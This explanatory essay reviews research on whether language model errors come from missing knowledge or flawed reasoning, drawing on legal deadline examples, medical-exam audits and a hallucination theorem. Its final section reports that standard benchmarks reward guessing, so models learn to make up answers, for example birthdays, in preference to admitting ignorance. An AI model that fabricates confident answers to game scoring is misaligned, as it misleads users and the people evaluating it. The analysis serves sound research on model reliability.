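# Do language model errors come from flawed reasoning or missing knowledge? The evidence, and what it means for medicine and law

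## What counts as a knowledge error and what counts as a reasoning error

Large language models are the text-producing computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People now ask them medical, legal and tax questions, and some of the answers are wrong. The model may lack a fact that the question depends on, or it may have the fact but fail to produce it or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers disagree about which of these problems causes most errors, and the answer matters because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

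### How a model stores facts and produces text

A model splits the user's text (the prompt) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, one token is added to the text, and the process repeats. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model from 2024 with 36 layers.

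How the layers change the numbers depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Facts in the training text end up in the weights without anyone entering them by hand. In a simple example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one unit becomes active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, another stands for "in San Francisco", and a strong weight between them stores the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Wei and colleagues' test question was which continent Kenya is in. The prompt contains the country and the word "continent" but not the answer, so "Africa" has to come from the weights. A model's stored knowledge is whatever it can state in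 this way, without documents or search.

Matching each fact to one weight oversimplifies how language models store knowledge. The review *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) says facts are stored mainly in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately. But *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that a model usually needs several layers, often not adjacent, to produce even a simple fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. For most of the facts examined in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, at least one other set of layers could do the same job. The paper describes storage and retrieval as far from well understood. So nobody can look inside a model to check whether it holds a given legal deadline, and researchers mostly infer this from its answers.

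Models can also produce intermediate text before an answer. This text is called written reasoning, or chain of thought, and models trained to produce a lot of it are called reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, sits high until ground, and is dry until drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained how a white cube might look dark in coffee. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Written reasoning can improve an answer because each new token depends on the earlier ones, but it does not necessarily reflect what determined the answer. Researchers call it faithful when it does.

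Retrieval gives the model a second source of facts by fetching documents and placing them in the prompt. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI, retrieval makes invented citations rarer but cannot guarantee that a retrieved source is up to date or supports the claim attached to it.

### One wrong answer, four causes

Suppose a party must file an appeal within 30 days of a judgment. The court enters the judgment on 3 March, and the party files on 4 April. A user asks a model whether the appeal is in time, and the model answers yes.

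The answer is wrong because the appeal is two days late. The ordinary limit for civil appeals in the US federal courts is 30 days, under the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026), one federal appeals court's edition of the national rules. The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026) excludes the day of the judgment and counts every day after it, including weekends and the last day. That makes 4 March day 1, 31 March day 28 and 2 April day 30.

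Suppose first that the model never learned the limit because its training text contained too little about appeals, so it makes up a plausible figure, such as 45 days. This is a knowledge gap because the needed fact is neither stored in the model nor given in the prompt.

Or suppose the model has stored the limit. It writes "within 30 days" when completing a textbook sentence on civil appeals, but gives 60 for this party and these dates. That is a recall failure, in which the model knows the fact but does not produce it when the question calls for it. Sixty is an easy mistake to make because Rule 4 allows 60 days when the United States or one of its agencies is a party. If the model had written in its reasoning that the government was a party here, the error would be misapplying the right rule rather than failing to recall it.

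In another version, the model writes that the limit is 30 days and then counts to 4 April. This is a reasoning failure because the model has the facts it needs and still draws the wrong conclusion. But a miscount can also come from missing knowledge, because counting rules are themselves law and differ between places. British employment claims use periods "beginning with" an event, which include the day of the event, so 30 days from 3 March would end on 1 April. A model that reaches 4 April by skipping a weekend may never have learned that weekends count, which would make its error a gap in its knowledge of the counting rule.

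The fourth cause is a fact missing from the prompt. The user writes that the client received the judgment on 6 March but leaves out that the court entered it on 3 March. Thirty days from 6 March run to 5 April, so "in time" follows from the dates in the prompt. This is also a knowledge gap by the definition above, but training could not have given the model that date. A careful lawyer would have asked for it. A "late" answer can also be wrong because the user left out a fact, such as a motion for a new trial. Under Rule 4, if a party makes that motion within the time allowed, the 30 days restart when the court disposes of it.

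The terms "hallucination" and "omission" describe what is wrong with an answer, whatever caused it. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The 45 days and the 60 days are both hallucinations. An omission is the absence of a needed step, test or warning. A model may have made an omission if it correctly gives 2 April but does not mention that a motion for a new trial could move the date.

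Errors like the miscount also occur with real judgments. In *Time as Structure*, Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) gave four models the relevant statute and the text of six British employment judgments, with the courts' conclusions on timing removed. One judgment fell under two statutes, which made seven tests. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, applied the counting convention correctly in all seven, but in two of them its arithmetic showed that the claim was late and its verdict was "in time". The three GPT models together contradicted their arithmetic in 6 of 21 responses, always by calling a late claim "in time", which is the harmful direction for a claimant. The three weaker models mostly failed earlier, when applying the counting convention, and models also started the count from the wrong event. The required format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the GPT models may have settled on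 a verdict before doing the calculation. Seven tests are far too few to estimate how often these errors happen.

Researchers define knowledge errors and reasoning errors differently. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from available knowledge, but counts as a reasoning failure any response that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance or factual correctness. Under that definition, the error of the model that never learned the limit would be a reasoning failure. Percentages from studies with such different definitions are hard to compare.

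### A test for each cause

Each definition implies an experiment. To look for a knowledge gap, supply the fact and see whether the error goes. That alone cannot tell a gap from a recall failure, because a reminder of the limit would cure both. So the researcher also asks for the fact by itself ("How long does a party have to appeal a civil judgment?"). A question that tests the needed fact separately from the task that uses it is a paired probe. To look for a reasoning failure, hold the facts fixed, change the reasoning, for instance by putting a correct day count in place of the model's own, and see whether the answer changes. In clean cases the results would come out like this:

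| Cause of the wrong answer | Gives 30 days when asked for the limit alone? | What corrects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the limit | No | Stating the limit |
| Has the limit, gives 60 days here | Yes | Stating the limit |
| States 30 days and miscounts | Yes | A correct count |
| Prompt leaves out the date of entry | Yes | The date of entry |

Real cases are harder to classify, partly because the wording of a question affects whether a model can produce a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two standards. A fact counts as stored if the model is given the Wikipedia passage it came from, cut off just before the answer, and supplies the fact in more than half of its attempts. Answering a direct question placed after the same passage also counts. A fact counts as known only if the model passes four further questions with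 varied wording, two of which run in the reverse direction. Many facts meet the first standard but not the second, even in models as recent as GPT-5.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) give the model a smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer, and let it finish. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on longer answers in 16 open models. Because the hint gives away part of the answer, they treat a correction as a reason for further tests, not as proof that the model had the fact. If the answer is as short as "30", the first token may be the whole answer, and the test would show nothing.

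A correct answer does not prove that the steps were sound, either. Zhyrko and colleagues found one correct figure produced by two errors that cancelled each other out. A model that gets a deadline wrong by a day will also still reach the correct verdict on a claim that is two months late.

The right fix depends on the cause of the error. Retrieval, a larger model or more training text can fill a knowledge gap. Recall failures look identical to gaps in an accuracy score, as Calderon and colleagues point out, but they call for work on how the model uses knowledge it already has. More documents will not help a model that miscounts, so it makes sense to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code. Zhyrko and colleagues did this, and their program reproduced six of the seven tribunal rulings when given verified facts. The missing date of entry has to come from the client or the court. These errors also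 need different checks. A clerk who looks up Rule 4 will catch the 45 days and the 60 days in a minute, but will pass the miscounted answer because it quotes the rule correctly. The clerk would need a calendar to find the miscount and the court's record of the case to find the missing date.

### Early attempts to sort the errors

The first widely noticed attempts to sort errors this way came from medicine. The models they tested have long been superseded, but their categories have lasted. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT, a descendant of OpenAI's GPT-3, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. They used the phrase "Let's think step by step" and variants of it to prompt the model to write out its reasoning. A doctor then read 50 samples and marked each for errors of reasoning, knowledge and reading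 comprehension.

InstructGPT got 34 of the 50 questions wrong. The doctor found a reasoning error in 29 of those, wrong or insufficient knowledge in 25, and a misreading in 17. These counts don't establish that most medical errors are failures of reasoning, because at least 20 of the 34 samples must have contained both a reasoning error and a knowledge error, and the marks don't identify which of the two produced the wrong answer. The doctor was also the only reader, and marked a type of error if it appeared at least once in a sample. Four of the 16 correct answers also had a knowledge error in their reasoning.

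One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The question asked which factor most strongly pointed to a poor outcome for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. Under one version of the prompt, InstructGPT wrote that children generally do better than adults and that the boy's chromosomal abnormality was a bad sign, and it correctly chose the abnormality. Under another, it wrote that children under ten relapse far more often, and it chose his age. The error looks like a reasoning failure because the answer changed with the reasoning, but it looks more like a failure of recall because the two runs differed largely in a fact that the model got right once and wrong once.

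Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, similarly classified the errors of the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. A logical error meant that the response found the relevant information but failed to turn it into the right answer, such as by recommending the contraceptive pill to a woman who has trouble taking pills regularly. An information error meant that the response missed a key fact, such as by recommending antibiotics for sinusitis on the false premise that most cases are bacterial. Of 74 wrong answers, 29 had only a logical error, 20 had only an information error, 22 had both, and 3 had errors of arithmetic or statistics. The information category was loose, since it also included cases where ChatGPT overlooked details in the question. Those are misreadings, which more medical knowledge would not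 fix.

The same study includes an early version of the test that supplies the missing fact. On two sets of 100 questions from a commercial question bank, adding the bank's own tip for students raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 44 to 56 percent and from 42 to 53 percent, but most of the errors remained. A tip can guide the reasoning as well as supply a fact, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to added knowledge.

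*Utility of ChatGPT as a preparation tool for the Orthopaedic In‐Training Examination* used similar labels on another exam and found the opposite ranking, with informational errors the most common cause of ChatGPT's wrong answers. An exam for trainee surgeons may require more specialised facts, in which case the ranking depends on the questions as much as on the model.

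## The view that most errors are failures of reasoning

Researchers who hold this view accept that models sometimes lack facts, but they argue that large models have already learned most of the facts that ordinary professional questions depend on. They therefore think the remaining errors mostly arise when a model has to combine facts or apply them to a particular case. If that is right, training on more medical or legal text would do little to remove these errors. The evidence comes from experiments that test whether a model has the relevant facts and then whether it can use them.

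### The compositionality gap

The simplest of these experiments use questions that take two steps. To name the capital of Hamlet's country, a model needs to know that Hamlet was a prince of Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small open models on 20 such questions. Together, the models answered 119 of 120 single-step questions correctly, but each got only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions right. A typical error was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark".

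Press and colleagues had documented the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models in 2022, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those where it answers both single steps correctly. Suppose a model is given 100 two-step questions and answers both single steps correctly for 60 of them. If it gets 45 of those 60 two-step questions right, the gap is the remaining 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. The other 40 questions are excluded because the model lacks at least one of the facts.

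The gap has narrowed in newer models but has not closed. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks: naming the capital of the country where a park lies, giving the birth year of a book's author, translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling the total. Across Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, though the instruction-tuned version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion model. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49 percent, against 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. DeepSeek's V3 had a gap of 41 percent, against 31 percent for its reasoning model R1. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found lower rates, up to 18 percent, on two-step questions that cross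 languages.

Part of the variation comes from the format. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the models ten solved examples and then a question with no instructions, so the models had to infer the task from the examples. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a valid Spanish synonym counted as an error.

The gap also may not measure reasoning. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which reviews earlier work on models' internals, a model often retrieves the bridge correctly, but its later layers then fail to use it. If "Denmark" emerges in a late layer, the earlier layers that could have supplied "Copenhagen" may already have run. Writing "Denmark" down would help, because the word would then pass through all the layers. On this account, the error is close to a recall failure.

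A correct answer can also give the false impression that a model reasoned through the intermediate steps. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick usually found no trace of the director's name in the model's layers. It may have gone straight from film to year. Other tasks, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish, did leave a clear trace of the intermediate word. The route a model took was only weakly related to how often it was right.

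Training also affects whether models can combine facts. In a controlled experiment with 100,000 individuals, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked models for facts such as the birthday of one person's friend. For a held-out group, models recalled single facts with up to 97 percent accuracy, but in most versions of the experiment they rarely combined two facts they had just given correctly.

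### When the model reliably knows the facts

One correct answer doesn't show that a model reliably knows a fact, so the usual measure can count an unreliable memory as a failure to combine facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a question only if the model gave each fact consistently across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. This stricter rule removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases the ordinary method would have accepted.

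Their questions concern historical dates. The easiest ask which of two events more than 50 years apart came first. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were almost equally reliable on the individual facts, at 88 to 90 percent. Of the easy questions that passed both checks, Qwen3-8B got none of 17 wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 3 of 25 wrong, and DeepHermes-3 got 9 of 19 wrong. DeepHermes-3 had been trained to imitate written reasoning, while Qwen3-8B's training had rewarded correct final answers. The samples are tiny and the models differ in other ways, but such a large difference in error rates is hard to explain by how well each model knows the dates.

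A training experiment strengthens the argument. Yu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which failed on 70 percent of the questions that combined four facts, and rewarded it for correct answers to questions of that type. Failures fell to between 8 and 25 percent, depending on the amount and kind of training, while its reliability on single facts changed by only 1 to 3 points. But even after training on questions with up to six facts, the model still failed on more than 70 percent of those with eight.

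Longer written reasoning had a similar effect. The normal test allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, but when Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it corrected 23 of the 32 failures that the researchers re-examined. Better recall is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model's reliability on single facts fell from 88 to 82 percent.

The most direct evidence comes from tests that put every necessary fact in the prompt. Yu and colleagues invented families, places and quantities that could not have been in any model's training data, and gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts it needed. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and they report that it still got the main question wrong in 88.9 percent of those 36. Their breakdown by type of question adds up to 28 errors, or 78 percent. On either figure, the model usually failed to combine the facts even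 when it had answered every sub-question correctly. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found a milder form of this problem in larger models. DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced partly correct chains of reasoning from retrieved evidence even when they took the right number of steps.

Reasoning failures as strictly defined do exist, and they can be very common in small models, although how common is less certain. Yu and colleagues re-examined 251 apparent failures and judged 28 percent to be problems of scoring or format in answers whose reasoning was largely sound. Sorting dates is also very different from treating patients, and every model in these experiments is either small or since superseded.

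### Kim and colleagues' audit of medical errors

In medicine, this view often rests on *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, a 2025 study by Kim, Jeong and colleagues from MIT and other institutions. They tested seven general models and four specialised in medicine. The median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6 percent of the time, and the median medical model 51.3 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best, at 87.6 percent, and exceeded 97 percent when the prompt asked for written reasoning. Written reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4 percent of the comparisons. According to the revised abstract, physician audits traced 64 to 72 percent of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

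Together, these results support the view that most errors are failures of reasoning. Extra medical training doesn't seem to prevent the errors, telling a model to reason step by step removes many of them without adding any facts, and doctors who review the remaining errors mostly find bad reasoning. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, repeats the 64 percent figure as a reason to do more than add medical training data, but cautions that the figure comes from one study and one dataset.

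The claim that 64 to 72 percent of errors are failures of reasoning calls for more caution. It doesn't appear in the abstract of the version posted in March 2025, and the revised abstract doesn't give the number of cases, doctors or errors behind it. In the one physician review that the paper describes in detail, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise read the responses of five models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They labelled each hallucination by type and by the risk it posed. The labels in the published example, such as "time unsupported" and "condition unsupported", describe what was wrong with the text but not why the model got it wrong. The paper breaks down its error rates by task and by model but not by cause, so readers can't derive the 64 to 72 percent figure from this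 review.

The annotators also disagreed a good deal about the type of hallucination. Their agreement was 0.27 on an index where 1 would mean that they always chose the same labels. In the published example, GPT-4o had written a timeline for a man with muscle weakness, bruising and teeth that fell out. One annotator objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another objected to how it handled two earlier visits to the doctor, and a third said that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department in the wrong places. If doctors differ this much about what the error is, they are unlikely to judge its cause more reliably.

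The choice of tasks may also have tilted the results toward reasoning errors. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Asking for a timeline creates opportunities for temporal errors. The case report also supplies the events and test results, so gaps in medical knowledge are less likely to show. An audit of these tasks could therefore find mostly causal or temporal errors even if the same models often lacked facts when answering questions from memory.

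The error rates don't fit the view especially well either. Diagnosis seems to require the most inference of the three tasks, yet Kim and colleagues report that it had the lowest overall error rates, from 0 to 22 percent depending on the model. GPT-4o's error rate reached 24.6 percent for ordering events and 18.7 percent for laboratory results. Many of the mistakes they describe are omissions of details in the report, such as a patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use or a dangerously high lactate level. These omissions may come from careless reading as easily as from bad inference, though they aren't gaps in medical knowledge.

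A separate count shows that the result depends on how much a model infers. According to the trade publication TechTarget, researchers found 44 cases of incorrect reasoning, 21 inconsistencies with the medical events and 2 errors of chronology in medical summaries by GPT-4o. Reasoning therefore made up about two-thirds of the errors, close to the MIT group's range. GPT-4o's summaries were long and made many inferences, while Llama 3's were shorter and made fewer, which left fewer opportunities for incorrect reasoning.

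### General models against medical models

The comparison between general and medical models has stronger statistical support than the audit. Seven general and four medical models make 28 pairings, and the reported test statistic (a Mann–Whitney U of 27) means that the general model did better in about 27 of them, which would rarely happen by chance.

These results don't show that medical training is useless, because the general models were newer and had been developed far more extensively. The first version compared medical models including PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, all built on Meta's early Llama models, with general models including o1-preview, o3-mini and GPT-4o. The revised version added a more recent medical model, Google's MedGemma, which scored between 28.6 and 61.9 percent. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built on, since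 the two would differ only in the medical training.

The result also does not separate reasoning from knowledge. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) identifies the benchmark as Med-HALT, which has three reasoning tests and four memory tests. In the reasoning tests, a model has to judge a suggested answer, notice that none of the options is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. The memory tests ask it to match papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with their titles, links and identification numbers. Reasoning cannot recover an identification number that a model never learned, so a general model trained on more text could lead on the memory tests simply because it has memorised more.

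*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a later review, interprets the result this way, suggesting that broad training gives a model a factual grounding that narrow medical training can erode. Kim and colleagues themselves credit "broad knowledge integration" alongside reasoning. The 25-point difference can therefore support either side of the dispute.

Their survey of professionals is sometimes cited alongside these results. They collected 70 complete responses between September and December 2024. Of the respondents, 91.8 percent had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7 percent thought these could harm patients. The abstract describes the respondents as clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, while 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. The survey is evidence that people who use these tools encounter errors, but its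 only evidence about causes is the opinions of respondents, who pointed to limits in both the training data and the design of the models.

### Jullien and colleagues' paired probes

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tries to separate flawed reasoning from missing knowledge in medicine by pairing each task with its own check of the model's knowledge. It uses 40 short clinical items, ten in each of four families. Each item has a premise, such as a description of a patient or a trial result, and a statement. The model must label the statement "entailment" if it follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, or "neutral" if the premise leaves it open.

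Every item also comes with a pair of probes, which are statements the model marks as true or false. One correctly states the medical or scientific point the item depends on, and the other is a false version of it. The six models tested were o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2 3B. They answered every item ten times, with and without written reasoning.

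The reported averages are 0.918 on the probes and 0.25 on the tasks, where 1 is a perfect score, but the individual models' scores on the tasks average 0.21. In the table below, the two columns for all models combine results from both kinds of prompt, and the columns for single models show results with written reasoning.

| Family | What the model must judge | Probes, all models | Tasks, all models | Tasks, o3 | Tasks, Llama 3.2 3B |
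|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Whether results show that a treatment worked | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Compositional grounding | Whether the drug, dose and patient fit together | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Epistemic verification | Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Risk state abstraction | How serious a possible harm is | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

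The models were also consistent across repeated attempts at the same item, with about 87 percent of answers having the same label, so random slips can't explain the low scores. Jullien and colleagues conclude that models "know the rule, but do not know when or how to use it". They attribute this to the lack of a structured internal model of the clinical world, which they don't expect scale alone to provide.

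Their metformin item shows how the test works. The premise describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. Her eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 25. Doctors should not prescribe metformin when eGFR is below 30, because the drug then carries a much higher risk of lactic acidosis, a rare and potentially fatal build-up of acid. The statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys in the long term.

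The expected answer is "contradiction". One response gave that answer, noting that the patient's kidney disease rules out metformin. Another answered "neutral", reasoning that metformin is a standard drug for blood sugar but has no established record of protecting the kidneys, and did not mention the danger.

The probe for this item is the statement that the dose is contraindicated because an eGFR below 30 greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, and the models marked it true. The false version is that the dose is acceptable in severe kidney disease and adds no risk. In this family, every model except Llama 3.2 3B scored at least 0.96 on the probes. Jullien and colleagues therefore attribute the response that overlooked her kidneys to a failure to apply knowledge the models had.

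### What the probes and labels measure

The probe includes the threshold, the danger and the link between them, so the model only has to confirm them, which tests recognition. The task includes no reminder of the kidney rule, so a model that overlooks it may have failed at recall rather than reasoning. A better probe would require the model to supply the lowest eGFR at which a doctor may prescribe metformin.

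Another of their items shows the difference more clearly. A 52-year-old man on holiday has had a blocked, crusty nose, tiredness and widespread muscle pain for several months, and the statement to be judged is that he needs urgent outpatient evaluation. The correct answer is "entailment" because the symptoms suggest granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare and dangerous inflammation of the blood vessels. Jullien and colleagues say the models failed at the start because they never brought up the disease. But the template for such probes names the serious condition and asks whether the findings rule it out, so a model can pass without being able to think of the disease from the symptoms.

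The probes may also be easier than they look. In each template, the true statement is the cautious one, and the false statement plays down a danger or overstates the evidence. A model that always favored the cautious statement would do well without knowing any thresholds. Random guessing would also score higher on the probes (0.5) than on the three-way tasks (0.33).

A more serious doubt is whether the labels are correct. The paper defines two sentences as contradictory if they can't both be true. A drug can be too dangerous to prescribe and still lower a patient's blood sugar, so the metformin premise doesn't clearly make the statement false. A careful reader who thought the claimed kidney protection was unproven might well choose "neutral". The response that did so still has a serious fault, because it omits the kidney risk, which a doctor or patient would need to know about, but the label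 is a poor way to detect that omission.

In one case Jullien and colleagues themselves praise a response for correctly answering "neutral", although their template for this family gives "contradiction" as the label. In the premise, 8 of 20 wounds had healed by day 14 after treatment with silver sulfadiazine cream. The statement is that the cream speeds up healing. There was no comparison group, so the result neither proves nor disproves the claim. If the scoring followed the template, the response they praise got no credit.

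The instructions also differ. The probe prompt tells the model to use established medical knowledge. The task prompt only asks for the relationship between the statement and the premise, and it doesn't define the three labels. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction to judge from the premise alone. In the metformin item, that would mean ignoring the rule the item is meant to test.

The pattern of scores fits this explanation. A model that guessed would average 0.33, but o3 scored 0.00 on two families despite scoring between 0.86 and 1.00 on their probes. Zero out of a hundred attempts looks more like consistent disagreement with the answer key than an inability to reason. With written reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B, which had the weakest medical knowledge of the six models, slightly outscored o3 overall. Written reasoning raised the average task score by only 0.03, and it should have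 helped more if the models were failing to combine known facts, as Yu and colleagues found Qwen3-8B did.

The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were "neutral", so it's impossible to say exactly how much of the gap the labels explain. If every wrong answer in the metformin family were "neutral" and counted as correct, the average task score would rise from 0.21 to 0.45, closing about a third of the gap to the probes. Doing the same for the causal family as well would raise the average to 0.58 and close about half the gap. These assumptions are generous, since some of the wrong answers were "entailment" and the causal family's scores may already treat "neutral" as correct. But the calculation leaves out the other two families, where "neutral" is also defensible for some items, such as the man on holiday.

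Some of the errors are errors under any reasonable reading of the labels. One patient has fever, flank pain, painful urination and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. A response stated that the evidence supported a urinary tract infection, then answered that the premise contradicted that diagnosis because the physician disagreed. In another item, a patient has mild fever and pain near the kidney. A response stated that "pneumonia seems unlikely", then agreed that pneumonia was ruled out. The needed facts were in the prompt or the response, so these are failures of reasoning. Jullien and colleagues don't count how many of the errors are of this kind, and with ten items in each family, they call their conclusions "indicative rather than definitive".

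## The view that most errors come from missing knowledge

Other researchers think models go wrong mainly on subjects their training text covered little or not at all. Facts such as the capital of Denmark appear often in that text, so a test of them will reveal few gaps in a model's knowledge. A county court's filing deadline or a rare side effect of a seldom-used drug may appear once or not at all. On this view, a model asked about them has nothing to reason from, so it makes something up.

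### How a model trained on true text makes false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known theoretical argument for this view. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Developers then train the resulting base model to be helpful and truthful, a stage called post-training. The researchers prove that a base model will, in general, produce some false statements even if it was trained only on true ones.

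Their proof links producing statements to judging them. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Now build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can serve as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

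error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model produces a false statement, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the test. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The judge can fail by accepting a false statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The model then produces the statement more than 1/|E| of the time, while it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. The judge can also fail by rejecting true statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 20 percent of the training text, and so 10 percent of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 20 percent of its own output below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a tiny probability,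 so together they fill only a small part of that 20 percent, and false statements must fill the rest. In both cases, the rate at which the model produces false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate on the test.

The two terms subtracted at the end are usually small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is close to zero because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones per person. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model that put too much or too little probability above the threshold could predict the text better by shifting that probability.

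The theorem links a base model's errors to how hard statements are to judge. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. But no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can judge whether a birthday is correct only if that person's birthday was in its training data.

### What happens if 20 percent of birthdays appear once

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 percent of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. It matters because, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next thing drawn will be new. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species recorded only once, the next sighting has about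 a one in five chance of being a new species.

By the same logic, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up next will belong to people whose birthdays the model never read. It can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong. For facts of this kind, with N statements in the training text, the theorem gives with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

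With 100 million statements, the two middle terms are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated base model must get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8 percent. The rounded claim that a base model should get at least 20 percent wrong holds for very large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that gets only about 20 percent wrong, so the guaranteed minimum can't be much higher than that.

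The model in this result memorises every birthday it has read, including those it read only once, and errs only on the ones it never read, so its errors are knowledge gaps in the strictest sense. The number of facts it read once indicates how many it never read.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't remove errors caused by missing knowledge. A base model learns to produce the phrase about as often as it appears in the text, and the people who wrote the text had different gaps in their knowledge than the model has.

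### Why models guess

The theorem's minimum error rate applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". It would be badly calibrated by the theorem's definition, but users wouldn't mind. Post-training could in principle move a model in that direction, so the theorem can't explain why finished products still make up facts such as birthdays.

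Their explanation is that the standard tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the ones that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adopts this argument and adds that language models used as graders tend to favour long answers and can mark fluent but false answers as correct.

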